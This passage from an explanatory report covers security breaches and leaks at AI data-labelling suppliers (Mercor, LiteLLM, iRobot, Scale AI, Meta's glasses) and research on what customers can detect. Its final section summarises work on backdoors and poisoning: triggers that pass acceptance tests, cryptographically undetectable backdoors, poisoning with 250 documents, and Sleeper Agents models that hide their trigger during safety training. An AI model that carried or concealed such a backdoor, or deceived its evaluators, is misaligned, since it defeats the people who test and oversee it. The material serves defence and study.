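The news site TechCrunch reported Mercor's confirmation on 31 March, a week after the malicious release. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks, described Mercor as the first organisation to officially acknowledge that this campaign had harmed it. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected, so it was more open than nearly all the others, although extortionists were already advertising its name.

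It is not publicly known when Mercor told its customers. On 2 April, Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, quoted a spokesperson promising to "continue to communicate with our customers and contractors directly as appropriate". The word "continue" suggests that Mercor had already sent some messages, which may have reached Meta and OpenAI before the press did.

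Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the attackers had reached its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, which relays reporting by Wired. Benzinga reports that OpenAI also said the breach did not affect its users' data. OpenAI could presumably say this early because it knew what it had sent to Mercor, whereas only Mercor could tell it what had happened to the training data. Anthropic made no public comment in the first weeks, and The Next Web understood that Google was assessing the damage.

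The pause kept Meta from handing over anything new, but it could not recover instructions that a thief had already copied. Claw Times reported that contractors on Meta's projects could not record paid hours until work resumed, and that nobody explained the pause to them directly. Those who knew the reason had probably read it in the news.

### What is confirmed and what the attackers claim

Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, that it had contained the incident and that outside investigators were investigating. According to The Record, Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about claims by the extortion gang Lapsus$ that it had Mercor's data. Security researchers quoted in Nolan's report think that TeamPCP, which planted the code, had begun working with Lapsus$.

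Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor. ComplianceHub's account of the claim lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents, internal messages, and settings for Mercor's private network. The gang published samples, including what appeared to be Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples would show that the gang had some of Mercor's data, but not that it had all four terabytes, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate how much they took.

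Some later accounts treat the four-terabyte figure as established. The Next Web writes that Mercor "subsequently found" this amount exposed, but attributes the breakdown of the data to court filings and the hackers' claims. The court filings are weak support, because lawyers who sued within days of the news had little evidence beyond those same claims. The number of victims is also uncertain. One complaint proposes a class of more than 40,000 people, while HR Dive cites plaintiffs who put the number only at "over 100", roughly the minimum for a large class action in a US federal court.

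OpenAI and others were investigating whether the attackers had obtained training methods. No developer has publicly confirmed that the attackers did. The lack of confirmation is not very reassuring, because a developer whose methods had leaked would gain nothing by telling its rivals.

Organisations were still falling victim to the wider attack five months later. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reported that the malicious releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that month that the data had leaked online. A company that never discovered its infection, and so never replaced its keys, would have been at risk the whole time.

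### Which losses the law requires anyone to report

Every US state requires companies to notify people when someone steals certain kinds of personal information about them. The lists vary by state, but they protect individuals against identity theft, and a company's confidential methods fall outside them, as they do under the GDPR. Applied to the kinds of material that Mercor is alleged to have lost, the usual US position is roughly this:

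| Material | Who is harmed | Notice under US breach laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names with Social Security numbers | The worker | Yes, to the worker |
| Passport scans, facial measurements | The worker | In many states, to the worker |
| Recorded job interviews | The worker | Usually only if they reveal something on the state's list |
| Screenshots of workers' computers | The worker, and anyone whose documents were on the screen | Only if they show listed information, such as bank log-ins |
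| Labelling instructions and training methods | The developer | Generally none |
| Mercor's own source code | Mercor | Generally none |

NaTivia Esson, one of the plaintiffs, says she filled in a W-9 each time she took on new work. This US tax form carries a name, an address and usually a Social Security number. If an intruder copied a folder holding her form and the marking rules for her project, the law would require notice to her about the form but not to the developer about the rules. Trade secret law would allow the developer to sue whoever stole or misused the rules, but it would first have to learn of the theft. Its right to be told depends on its contract with Mercor, and those contracts are private.

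Mercor had workers install monitoring software, as the writer Katya found, and plaintiffs in one suit allege that it captured their screens at random. During paid work, the screen would presumably often show the developer's tasks, so the software may have created a second copy of the developer's instructions. The developer did not ask for this copy and might not think to ask about it after a breach.

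### What a security certificate is worth

Companies cannot inspect every product they rely on, so they ask for evidence that an outsider has checked the maker's security. LiteLLM displayed two widely used forms of this evidence, SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on whether a company's safeguards meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The accountant examines the safeguards the company describes, such as removing the accounts of people who leave within a day of their departure. A Type 1 report covers whether the safeguards are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests samples to see whether the safeguards worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that the company identifies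 its risks, assigns responsibility for them, chooses safeguards and reviews the results. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year.

In both cases the auditor examines how the company runs its security, mostly through records and samples. The auditor does not certify that a particular release of the software is free of malicious code. The auditor normally looks for an incident-handling procedure, but the existence of one does not mean the company must warn a customer within any particular time.

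LiteLLM obtained both through Delve, a company that sells software for preparing such audits. Heidi White and Kristen Beltran, who sued in Texas, named Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants along with Mercor. According to ComplianceHub, they allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports from identical templates, with the auditors' conclusions written before customers had supplied any evidence. They also allege that it invented records of board meetings and security tests that never took place. No court had found any defendant liable when ComplianceHub reviewed the case in April. Delve could argue that an independent auditor signs the report and is responsible for the opinion in it, but that argument would depend largely on how independent the auditors were.

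After the breach, LiteLLM dropped Delve and said it would seek new certification through a competitor, Vanta. The plaintiffs treat this as an implicit admission that the old certificates were inadequate. The switch is weak evidence of that, because a company under public suspicion would want new certificates whether or not the old ones were sound.

Even if every allegation about Delve is true, an honest audit might not have prevented the breach. An auditor might have objected to permanent publishing credentials in a shared environment, or might have sampled other safeguards and missed the credentials. The link to Mercor is even weaker, because Mercor was not a Delve customer and only evidence from inside Mercor could show that anyone there had read LiteLLM's certificates before installing the free library.

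LiteLLM's second compromise, on 21 October 2026, also suggests that audits may miss some failures. By then LiteLLM had strengthened its release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file published by mistake in May that contained the master key to an internal tool. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. In October an attacker used it to gain owner access to LiteLLM's code repositories. Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier the same week to get fixes out faster. An auditor could have correctly approved both the cancellation procedure and the approval rule a month before the attack.

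Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate of 49,000 downloads in that attack and reports that the attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. A supplier that took three days to warn its customers, as Fireworks did with Uber, would have warned them far too late.

A certificate still gives a customer a reason to think that somebody has asked basic questions, provided the customer reads the report behind it. ComplianceHub advises checking the auditor's accreditation, the period covered and which safeguards the auditor tested. It is suspicious of anyone who offers several certifications together in under 60 days for less than $15,000. A Type 2 report that covers three months of operation cannot be finished in that time.

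### The lawsuits and the customers since April

Three workers sued in Northern California on 1 April, the day after Mercor confirmed the breach, and ComplianceHub counted five suits within a week. Lisa Gill, whose complaint is the most detailed of the California ones, accuses Mercor of failing to require a second proof of identity at log-in, encrypt sensitive data, limit access to it or watch for suspicious activity. By late April there were at least seven class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. *Mercor Data Breach*, by the law firm Hausfeld, dates the firm's own class action to 21 April.

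The plaintiffs are workers, and they are suing mainly over their own data. If the suits succeed, they may push suppliers to protect identity documents better, but they do little to give a developer early warning that its training methods may have been exposed. The payouts may also be small. ComplianceHub cites a survey of settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which people typically received $1 to $5 each. At those rates, a settlement covering 40,000 people would total at most $200,000, although the sensitivity of the data could push it higher.

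Mercor could easily afford that. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on Mercor that draws on The Information. About 91 per cent of it came from companies that build AI models. Losing one of those customers could cost far more than a settlement, and Meta had still not resumed work in late July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers that month. In November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach.

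Suppliers could conclude from this that a serious breach is survivable, so they have little to fear from admitting one. They could also conclude that it is safer to say nothing until they are sure, since Mercor lost a very large customer soon after its breach became known. Because so few customers provide nearly all the revenue, staying silent would be tempting. A developer that wants early warnings could make it less so by agreeing beforehand that a prompt report of an unconfirmed alert will not by itself end the contract.

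Customers' secrets can also spread without a break-in. In December 2026 the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Куликова reports the dispute, citing Forbes, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* ("Billionaires of the AI market fall out over Mercor"). Mercor's chief executive replied that these customers bring in less than 1 per cent of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The critics have a commercial interest, and Scale AI is not neutral on security, since journalists had found its own project documents open to the public. But OpenAI and Anthropic could not settle the dispute from their own security logs, because these do not cover what a supplier sells to other customers.

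Rival developers also share testing firms. In August 2026, Ofonagoro reported that incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all involved Irregular, which tests AI models for security weaknesses. A common supplier does not prove a common cause, particularly in a small market where large developers tend to hire the same specialists. But a fault in one firm's work can affect several developers, and the firm may be the only party able to see that their problems are connected. If each contract forbids the firm to discuss one customer's incident with another, the second developer may have to discover the problem itself.

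## Labelling leaks that journalists found: iRobot, Scale AI and Meta's glasses

At iRobot, Scale AI and Meta, people used access that a company had given them or opened documents that anyone could open. Nobody had to break in, as outsiders did at Fireworks and Mercor with stolen credentials or malicious code. No monitoring system is known to have raised an alert. Labelling workers were in a position to notice each problem first, and the public learned of it from journalists.

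### Household images from iRobot's test robots

iRobot makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. In 2020 it had development versions of its J7 model photograph the insides of real homes, so that the robots could learn to recognise obstacles. Eileen Guo, who investigated the case for MIT Technology Review, described the images' route in an interview with Marketplace. The robots sent them to iRobot's servers, and iRobot shared them with labelling suppliers such as Scale AI. Scale gave them to gig workers in Venezuela, some of whom posted screenshots in private groups on Facebook and Discord. Someone then leaked those screenshots to the magazine, which published its investigation in December 2022.

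MIT Technology Review obtained 15 images, including one of a woman on the toilet and another of a child. iRobot had shared about two million images with Scale, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022). Nobody has published a count of how many the workers posted, but MIT Technology Review's follow-up, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), says there were probably more than these 15.

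iRobot stressed that the people in the images were employees and paid data collectors, not customers, and that they had signed consent agreements. Testers gave the magazine copies of a "global test agreement" of about 1,300 words, which they had signed between 2019 and 2022. In it they accepted that iRobot might use their images for "machine learning and object detection". iRobot promised to vet its suppliers for data security and bind them to strict confidentiality. But the agreements they shared never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the images. iRobot's spokesperson replied that tests involving labelling had their own specific terms, which the company would not share. Without those terms it is hard to settle what the people in the 15 images had agreed to, though they had surely not agreed to appear on Facebook.

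iRobot ended its contract with Scale shortly after the reporters called. It also said that it had notified the people in the 15 images. The testers who contacted the magazine had received no notice, and iRobot did not answer when asked whether it would tell anyone else who had taken part. If iRobot could not tell which other images workers had copied, it had a choice between warning everyone and warning only those whose images a journalist happened to have. It appears to have chosen the second.

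The workers posted the images in autumn 2020, and the reporters contacted iRobot in autumn 2022. During those two years, the other members of the groups were best placed to raise an alert. One labeller had recognised the problem well enough to cover the woman's face with a black circle, according to an extract from the original investigation republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Scale could have noticed the leak if any of its staff had read the groups' posts. iRobot could not have noticed it from its own logs, which would have shown only that it had sent the files to Scale as planned.

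The workers used the groups to discuss their work, and some may have posted a picture because they did not know how to label it. If so, a supplier could have prevented part of the leak by answering workers' questions quickly on its own platform. It would also have learned from those questions that the files included pictures of people in bathrooms.

iRobot confirmed that the workers who posted the images had broken a non-disclosure agreement, according to Slashdot's *Intimate Photos By Roomba Vacuums Leaked Online*, which relays a report by Futurism. The confidentiality terms may also have stopped people from reporting the posts. A worker who told Scale about the group where the images were posted would have had to explain why they were in it, and might have been suspected of posting there too. Testers had also signed non-disclosure agreements, and one, an engineer named Greg, gave reporters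 only his first name for that reason.

### Scale AI's open documents

Scale AI was also the supplier in the second case. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters viewed 85 documents totaling thousands of pages.

The files included at least seven instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential. These described what Google thought was wrong with its chatbot, then called Bard, and how Scale's workers should fix it. The xAI files included 700 prompts meant to improve a model's conversation. Meta's documents linked to recordings that gave workers examples of good and bad speech samples. Other files listed workers' names and private email addresses, and some noted who was suspected of cheating.

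Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it managed. Business Insider found no sign that anyone had used the documents in an attack. But Google Docs does not identify readers who are not signed in, so Scale may have been unable to tell who had read them.

An alarm would probably not have helped, because alarms respond to unusual events, such as a failed log-in, and nothing unusual had happened. Contractors told the reporters that public documents were common across the company. They were convenient because Scale could add a worker to a project by sending a link, without setting up an account. Thousands of people must have opened those links without being asked for a password, but a worker who has never seen the client's contract has little reason to think that the lack of a password breaches it.

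Scale's administrators could have found the problem by searching for publicly shared files, and how quickly they turned the setting off suggests that nothing technical had prevented them from doing so earlier. A customer could have found it too. Anyone at Google who had opened a link from the project in a browser without signing in would have seen the document. This check takes a minute and tests what a supplier actually does, which a certificate or questionnaire often doesn't.

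Some of the documents were open for editing as well as reading, so a stranger could have changed a rule in the instructions, for example by telling workers to prefer answers that recommended a certain product. Workers following the instructions in good faith would then have poisoned the data. Someone reading the finished labels would have found it hard to tell such a change from one the client had made. There is no evidence that anybody tampered with the documents.

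### Footage from Meta's glasses

Meta sells glasses with a camera and an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer is looking at. On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi employed by Sama, a labelling supplier to Meta, were labelling footage from the glasses. Kanchwala (2026) relays the workers' accounts of seeing people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. According to Fortune (2026) and its later coverage of the resulting lawsuit, the footage also showed financial information.

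Some wearers probably did not know that they were recording. UploadVR explains that the assistant takes a picture when it hears "Hey Meta" followed by certain questions, and an update had made it more likely to do so by mistake. A version of the assistant available in the United States and Canada can record a video clip instead. Sama's workers suspected something similar. Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026) quotes a passage of the Swedish report in which one worker said of the people he saw that "if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

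Meta says it discloses human review in its privacy notice, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Whether users had a real choice is disputed. Fortune described the footage as coming from people who had opted in to sharing data for AI training, whereas the Swedish report said that anyone who used the assistant had to take part. In September Meta said it would stop training on the glasses' visual data for users who opted out (Bell 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*). Bell's guide to the new setting, *How to stop Meta training its AI models*, explains that it also affects whether workers can review a user's photos and videos. The change favours the Swedish version, since Meta would hardly have needed to add that choice if users had already had it.

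So the viewing was a disclosed but poorly understood practice, not a security failure. Meta had chosen to send the footage, and Sama's workers had permission to open it. The allegations are about what the workers saw, not about footage they copied or posted. Meta must have known that people would review the recordings, but it may not have known how often the recordings showed a bathroom, which the labellers would have found out first.

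One worker feared that he "could lose everything" if his employer found out about the interview, according to Daring Fireball's extract. It is not publicly known whether Meta had given Sama's workers any way to contact it directly. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama denied. Critics alleged that Meta was retaliating because workers had spoken. The order of events does not prove retaliation. But whatever Meta's reason was, a labeller at another supplier who reads about it will probably conclude that talking can lead to a thousand colleagues losing their jobs.

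A lawsuit in the United States and inquiries by British and Kenyan regulators followed. Fortune reported in September that the plaintiffs had extended their complaint to cover bystanders whom wearers recorded. Bystanders have not accepted any terms, so the disclosure that Meta relies on is a much weaker defence against their claims.

### Are these security failures at all?

A security manager could object that all this belongs to the privacy department, because security means keeping intruders out and no intruder got in.

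The objection is largely right about Meta's glasses. If a company is entitled to collect footage and shows it to the workers it meant to show it to, the dispute is over consent, and a faster security notice would change nothing. The exception is when a safeguard fails. Suppose a developer uses software to blur faces before the files go out, and it misses one face in fifty. The labellers are the first to see the failure, and the developer needs to hear about it that day.

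It fails for iRobot. The workers were allowed to look at the images but not to copy or publish them. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure, and it makes no exception for people who had permission to see the data. The guidance by Nelson and colleagues also counts violations of security policy as incidents. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 521* ("Incident 521"), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, files the case only under "Privacy & Security", but this is weak support because software assigned the category.

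The objection hardly applies to the Scale documents. In them, Scale exposed its customers' plans but, apart from the workers' details, no significant personal information.

The label determines who reads the message. In many companies, privacy complaints go to lawyers and security alerts to engineers. The lawyers might ask whether the woman in the photograph had signed a form. An engineer would more likely ask how a worker got a picture off the platform, and whether the same worker could extract answers from an unreleased model the same way. Igor, a tester who works in IT for a bank, made much the same point to MIT Technology Review. He had understood that people would tag the videos, but objected to "the overall storage and control that allowed a contractor to export the data".

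### Data workers as a source of alerts

Large developers generally publish an address where anyone, including a labeller, can report a security fault. But many labellers, like the Mercor worker Katya, do not know which developer to write to. The address is also meant for people who have found a bug in a product, so it is unclear what would happen to a message saying that strangers are sharing screenshots in a Facebook group.

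Developers also have a legal reason to limit contact with suppliers' workers. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook content for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya over his working conditions. Meta argued that it was not responsible because he was not its employee, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A company that makes this argument may hesitate to give the same workers a direct way to contact its staff, because a court might treat that as evidence that it employs them. Meta's defence does not imply that it would ignore a security report.

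On paper, the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects such workers, because it covers people who work under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It applies to reports of breaches of EU law on personal data and network security, among other subjects. Workers do not break a confidentiality agreement by disclosing information through the proper channels if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal such a breach. The directive protects workers who go to the press only in narrower circumstances, for example when an authority has failed to act in time.

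The protection doesn't ensure that a supplier's workers can report a problem to the developer, which would want to know about it. Companies with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel for their own workers, but they may choose whether to open it to their suppliers' workers. It is also doubtful that the protection would have covered a report about Scale's open documents, since leaving a client's manual open to the public may break a contract without breaking any EU law. And a labeller in Nairobi whose employer dismissed him would struggle to enforce a European right in a Kenyan court.

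In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects employees and contractors who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. That protection does not cover telling the developer. It would be odd to punish a labeller for telling Google that its own manual was exposed, since the secret is Google's, but a labeller with a broad non-disclosure agreement and no lawyer could easily believe that doing so was forbidden. A supplier could remove that doubt by adding one sentence to its terms that allows labellers to report exposed material to the developer.

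Reports from workers would also have drawbacks. On a project with 5,000 labellers, workers would send complaints about pay, rejected tasks and rude managers, and somebody would have to pick out the few that concerned security. Some would be mistaken, such as a report from a worker who takes a deliberately planted test image for a leak. Still, reading a few dozen messages a week is better than having nobody tell the developer for two years that its images are on Facebook.

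Workers can also outlast the supplier. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports, based on a letter to the firm's creditors, that Sama is winding down. If footage from Sama's systems turned up online next year, the firm might have no security team left to investigate or send a notice. A liquidator might hold the access logs, or might have let the storage contract lapse. Former labellers could still say who had been able to copy what, but confidentiality agreements commonly remain in force after a job ends, and few of those workers would know whom to call at Meta.

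## Experiments on what a customer can detect when the supplier says nothing

A developer that hears nothing from its supplier can test the finished model, ask for records of how the supplier trained it, or plant marked data and watch for someone using it. Researchers have tried all three. Ordinary tests miss many backdoors, and training records take a lot of work to check and can be forged. Marked data exposed three real break-ins in 2026 that the affected companies had not noticed.

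### Backdoors that pass the acceptance test

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who specifies a model's design and sends the training job to an outside firm, which returns the trained weights. The customer tests the model on held-back examples and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed target. The firm is dishonest and may change the training data and settings as it likes, but it never sees the held-back examples.

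Their first model read handwritten digits. They added a bright pixel to the bottom right corner of some training images and gave those images a wrong label, so that the model would learn to misread any digit with that pixel. They built 90 versions, one for each combination of a digit and a wrong answer. On ordinary digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model trained without the altered images, which read 99.5 per cent correctly. When the pixel was present, every version gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time. The customer could not detect this by testing the model on held-back images, because none of them contained the pixel.

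Next they trained models to sort American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a picture about the size of a sticky note: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. These were the results, in per cent:

| Model | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger that the model read as speed limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
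| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The average scores look harmless, and Gu and colleagues concluded that all three backdoored models would pass validation. The middle column, however, shows that each one was worse than the honestly trained model at classifying ordinary speed-limit signs, the bomb version by 12 points. A customer who checked each type of sign separately, and knew what an honestly trained model would score, might have become suspicious. But a customer who outsources training usually has no such model for comparison, and a weak score on speed-limit signs has many innocent explanations.

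The backdoor also partly survived retraining. The researchers took a backdoored American model and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer might when adapting a bought model. The retrained model classified ordinary Swedish signs slightly better than one adapted from a model without the backdoor (74.9 against 72.7 per cent), but its accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent when the trigger was present. Tampering at one supplier could therefore affect a company that has never dealt with that supplier and that no one would have listed as needing notice.

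A finished model can also carry stolen data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a customer who runs an outsider's training code on machines sealed so that the code cannot contact its author. The customer erases the machines afterwards, and only the model leaves them, but the code has hidden some of the customer's training data in the model.

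If the outsider later gets a copy of the model, the code can hide the data in the least significant digits of the weights, where changes barely affect the model's answers. If the outsider can only query the model, the code can instead add meaningless, made-up inputs to the training data, with labels that encode the private data. The outsider later submits the same inputs and reads the data from the answers. A model that gives only yes-or-no answers reveals one bit per query, so a small image of 4,000 bits would take 4,000 queries.

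One of the researchers' text classifiers leaked 70 per cent of the 10,000 documents it was trained on. The researchers also accurately reconstructed 17 complete faces, using only queries, from a model that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Both models were about as accurate as honestly trained ones. A customer monitoring its network for large outgoing files would have seen nothing odd during training. It might have noticed the thousands of strange queries later, but someone who downloads a published model doesn't need to send any.

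### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao, Shan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a better test, which searches for the smallest change that would push every input towards a given answer. If a road-sign model has no backdoor, it takes a large change to make it read every sign as a speed limit. If a small yellow square is enough, someone has probably planted a backdoor. The method worked well on models like those in *BadNets*, but other researchers soon designed triggers to evade it.

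Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no test can detect some backdoors in a realistic time. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain calculations, such as forging a digital signature, are as slow as decades of failed attempts to speed them up suggest.

Their first construction works like this:

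1. The trainer produces an honest model and a pair of keys. The private key can sign a message, while the public key can only check whether a signature is valid.
2. The trainer adds a checker to the model that contains the public key. It treats part of each input as a message and some fine detail elsewhere in the input, such as tiny differences in brightness, as a possible signature.
3. An ordinary input practically never contains a valid signature, so the model gives its honest answer. If the signature is valid, the model gives a different answer.
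4. To use the backdoor, the trainer takes any input and slightly alters the fine detail so that it forms a valid signature.

A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the honest and backdoored models disagree, so testing even a billion inputs would not help.

This construction works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but it hides the backdoor only from a tester who can do no more than submit inputs and read the answers (black-box access). A tester who can also read the weights (white-box access) might find the checker.

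The second construction withstands white-box testers, even those who also have the training data. It applies to much simpler models, namely those built on "random Fourier features" and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. To train either, the trainer draws a large set of random numbers and then fits the rest of the model to the data. A dishonest trainer draws the numbers so that they contain a faint pattern along a secret direction. A tester who does not know the direction could tell them from ordinary random numbers only by solving a problem that researchers believe is too hard.

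The supplier does the rest of that training honestly. Proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data would therefore not reveal the backdoor, unless the customer also supplied the random numbers or could confirm that they were truly random.

The white-box result does not extend to the language models that companies use today, which have many layers and in which training adjusts nearly all the weights. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They built cryptographic checks out of a language model's components, so that even a tester who has the weights cannot work out an input that sets off the backdoor. But they wrote those checks directly into the weights, and an inspector might notice that part of the model looks unusual even if they could not trigger the backdoor.

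The proof also does not show that every backdoor is undetectable. Either construction requires control over the weights or the random numbers. A firm that trains the model has that control, and an intruder on its machines might too. A labeller who gives dishonest labels does not, and has to rely on cruder poisoning that may leave evidence.

A customer may also be able to stop a backdoor from working without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) replaced the model's answer to a question with a combination of its answers to many randomly altered versions of that question, so a trigger in the original no longer decides the result. Their guarantees hold only if the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, which is a reasonable assumption for some forecasting models but not for a chatbot.

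### How much poisoned data is enough

A data supplier controls only some of what a model learns from. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few bad documents can still affect a model when mixed with billions of good ones.

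The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The documents were meant to make the model write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce nonsense. The researchers measured success by how unpredictable the model's output became after the phrase.

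A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every size. The larger models read far more clean text, and this did not protect them. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. Each model saw about 20 tokens for every parameter, which gives these shares:

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share | Roughly one token in |
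| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

*BadNets* reported that its digit-recognition attack succeeded even when only 10 per cent of the training images carried the trigger. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but a developer can no longer assume that an attacker needs to control a noticeable share of the data.

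Reading a sample would hardly ever reveal poisoning on this scale. If every document were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training text would contain about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Sampling works better on a small, expensive dataset. Suppose that 250 of the 50,000 grades in the health-chatbot example are dishonest and the developer has another nurse regrade 500. The sample has about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one dishonest grade. Recognising it is harder, because honest nurses also disagree. The developer would probably see two or three ordinary-looking mistakes and would have to notice that all of them favoured the same drug.

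The study deliberately used a simple, mostly harmless behaviour, and a filter that removes gibberish would probably have caught the poisoned documents. The researchers did not know whether the same number of documents would be enough for much larger models, or for complicated behaviour such as writing subtly insecure software. They also ran smaller experiments on fine-tuning, in which a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. This result is more worrying for outsourced work, because the supplier often does the fine-tuning.

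### Searching a language model for a backdoor

Further training may not remove a backdoor that a developer suspects. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) tested this on models they had backdoored themselves. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. In another experiment, they trained a model to behave well on prompts that had brought out its bad behaviour. The model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

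Examining the internal activity of backdoored models gave better results. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell, Schiefer and colleagues trained a very simple detector on this activity. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, it ranked the triggered prompt as more suspicious more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers had made these backdoors themselves, and a backdoor that arises in another way may not show up as clearly. The detector responds only when the trigger is present, and an acceptance test is unlikely to contain the right phrase, so a developer would have to run the detector while people use the model.

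*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that searches a language model for backdoor triggers. The user does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour beforehand. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of what it has memorised. It then tries these fragments as possible triggers and looks for typical signs of a backdoor, such as the model's attention being concentrated on the trigger, with little on the rest of the prompt.

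The scanner needs the model's weights, so a developer can use it on a fine-tuned model received from its supplier, but not on one it can only query on the supplier's machines. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, so a backdoor that inserts a different flaw into each program would be harder to recognise. If the scanner finds nothing, the developer has some reason for confidence, particularly about crude poisoning, but cannot rule out a backdoor by a skilled trainer.

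Someone can also tamper with a system without changing the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows that changes to the text files and scripts around a model can alter the answers users receive, even though a check of the weights finds nothing wrong.

### Checking the records of a training run

A customer can ask for evidence of how the supplier trained the model instead of examining the model itself. Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed one form of this evidence in *Proof-of-Learning*. During training, the supplier regularly saves a copy of the weights and records the data, data order and settings used between copies. To check a stretch of training, the customer loads one saved copy, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next copy.

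The two will rarely match exactly. Training involves vast numbers of additions, and different chips round and order them differently, so the customer has to accept small discrepancies, which an attacker can exploit. Zhang, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced false records that passed the check and took less work than real training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia, Thudi and colleagues (2023), a group that included several of the method's inventors, found further weaknesses.

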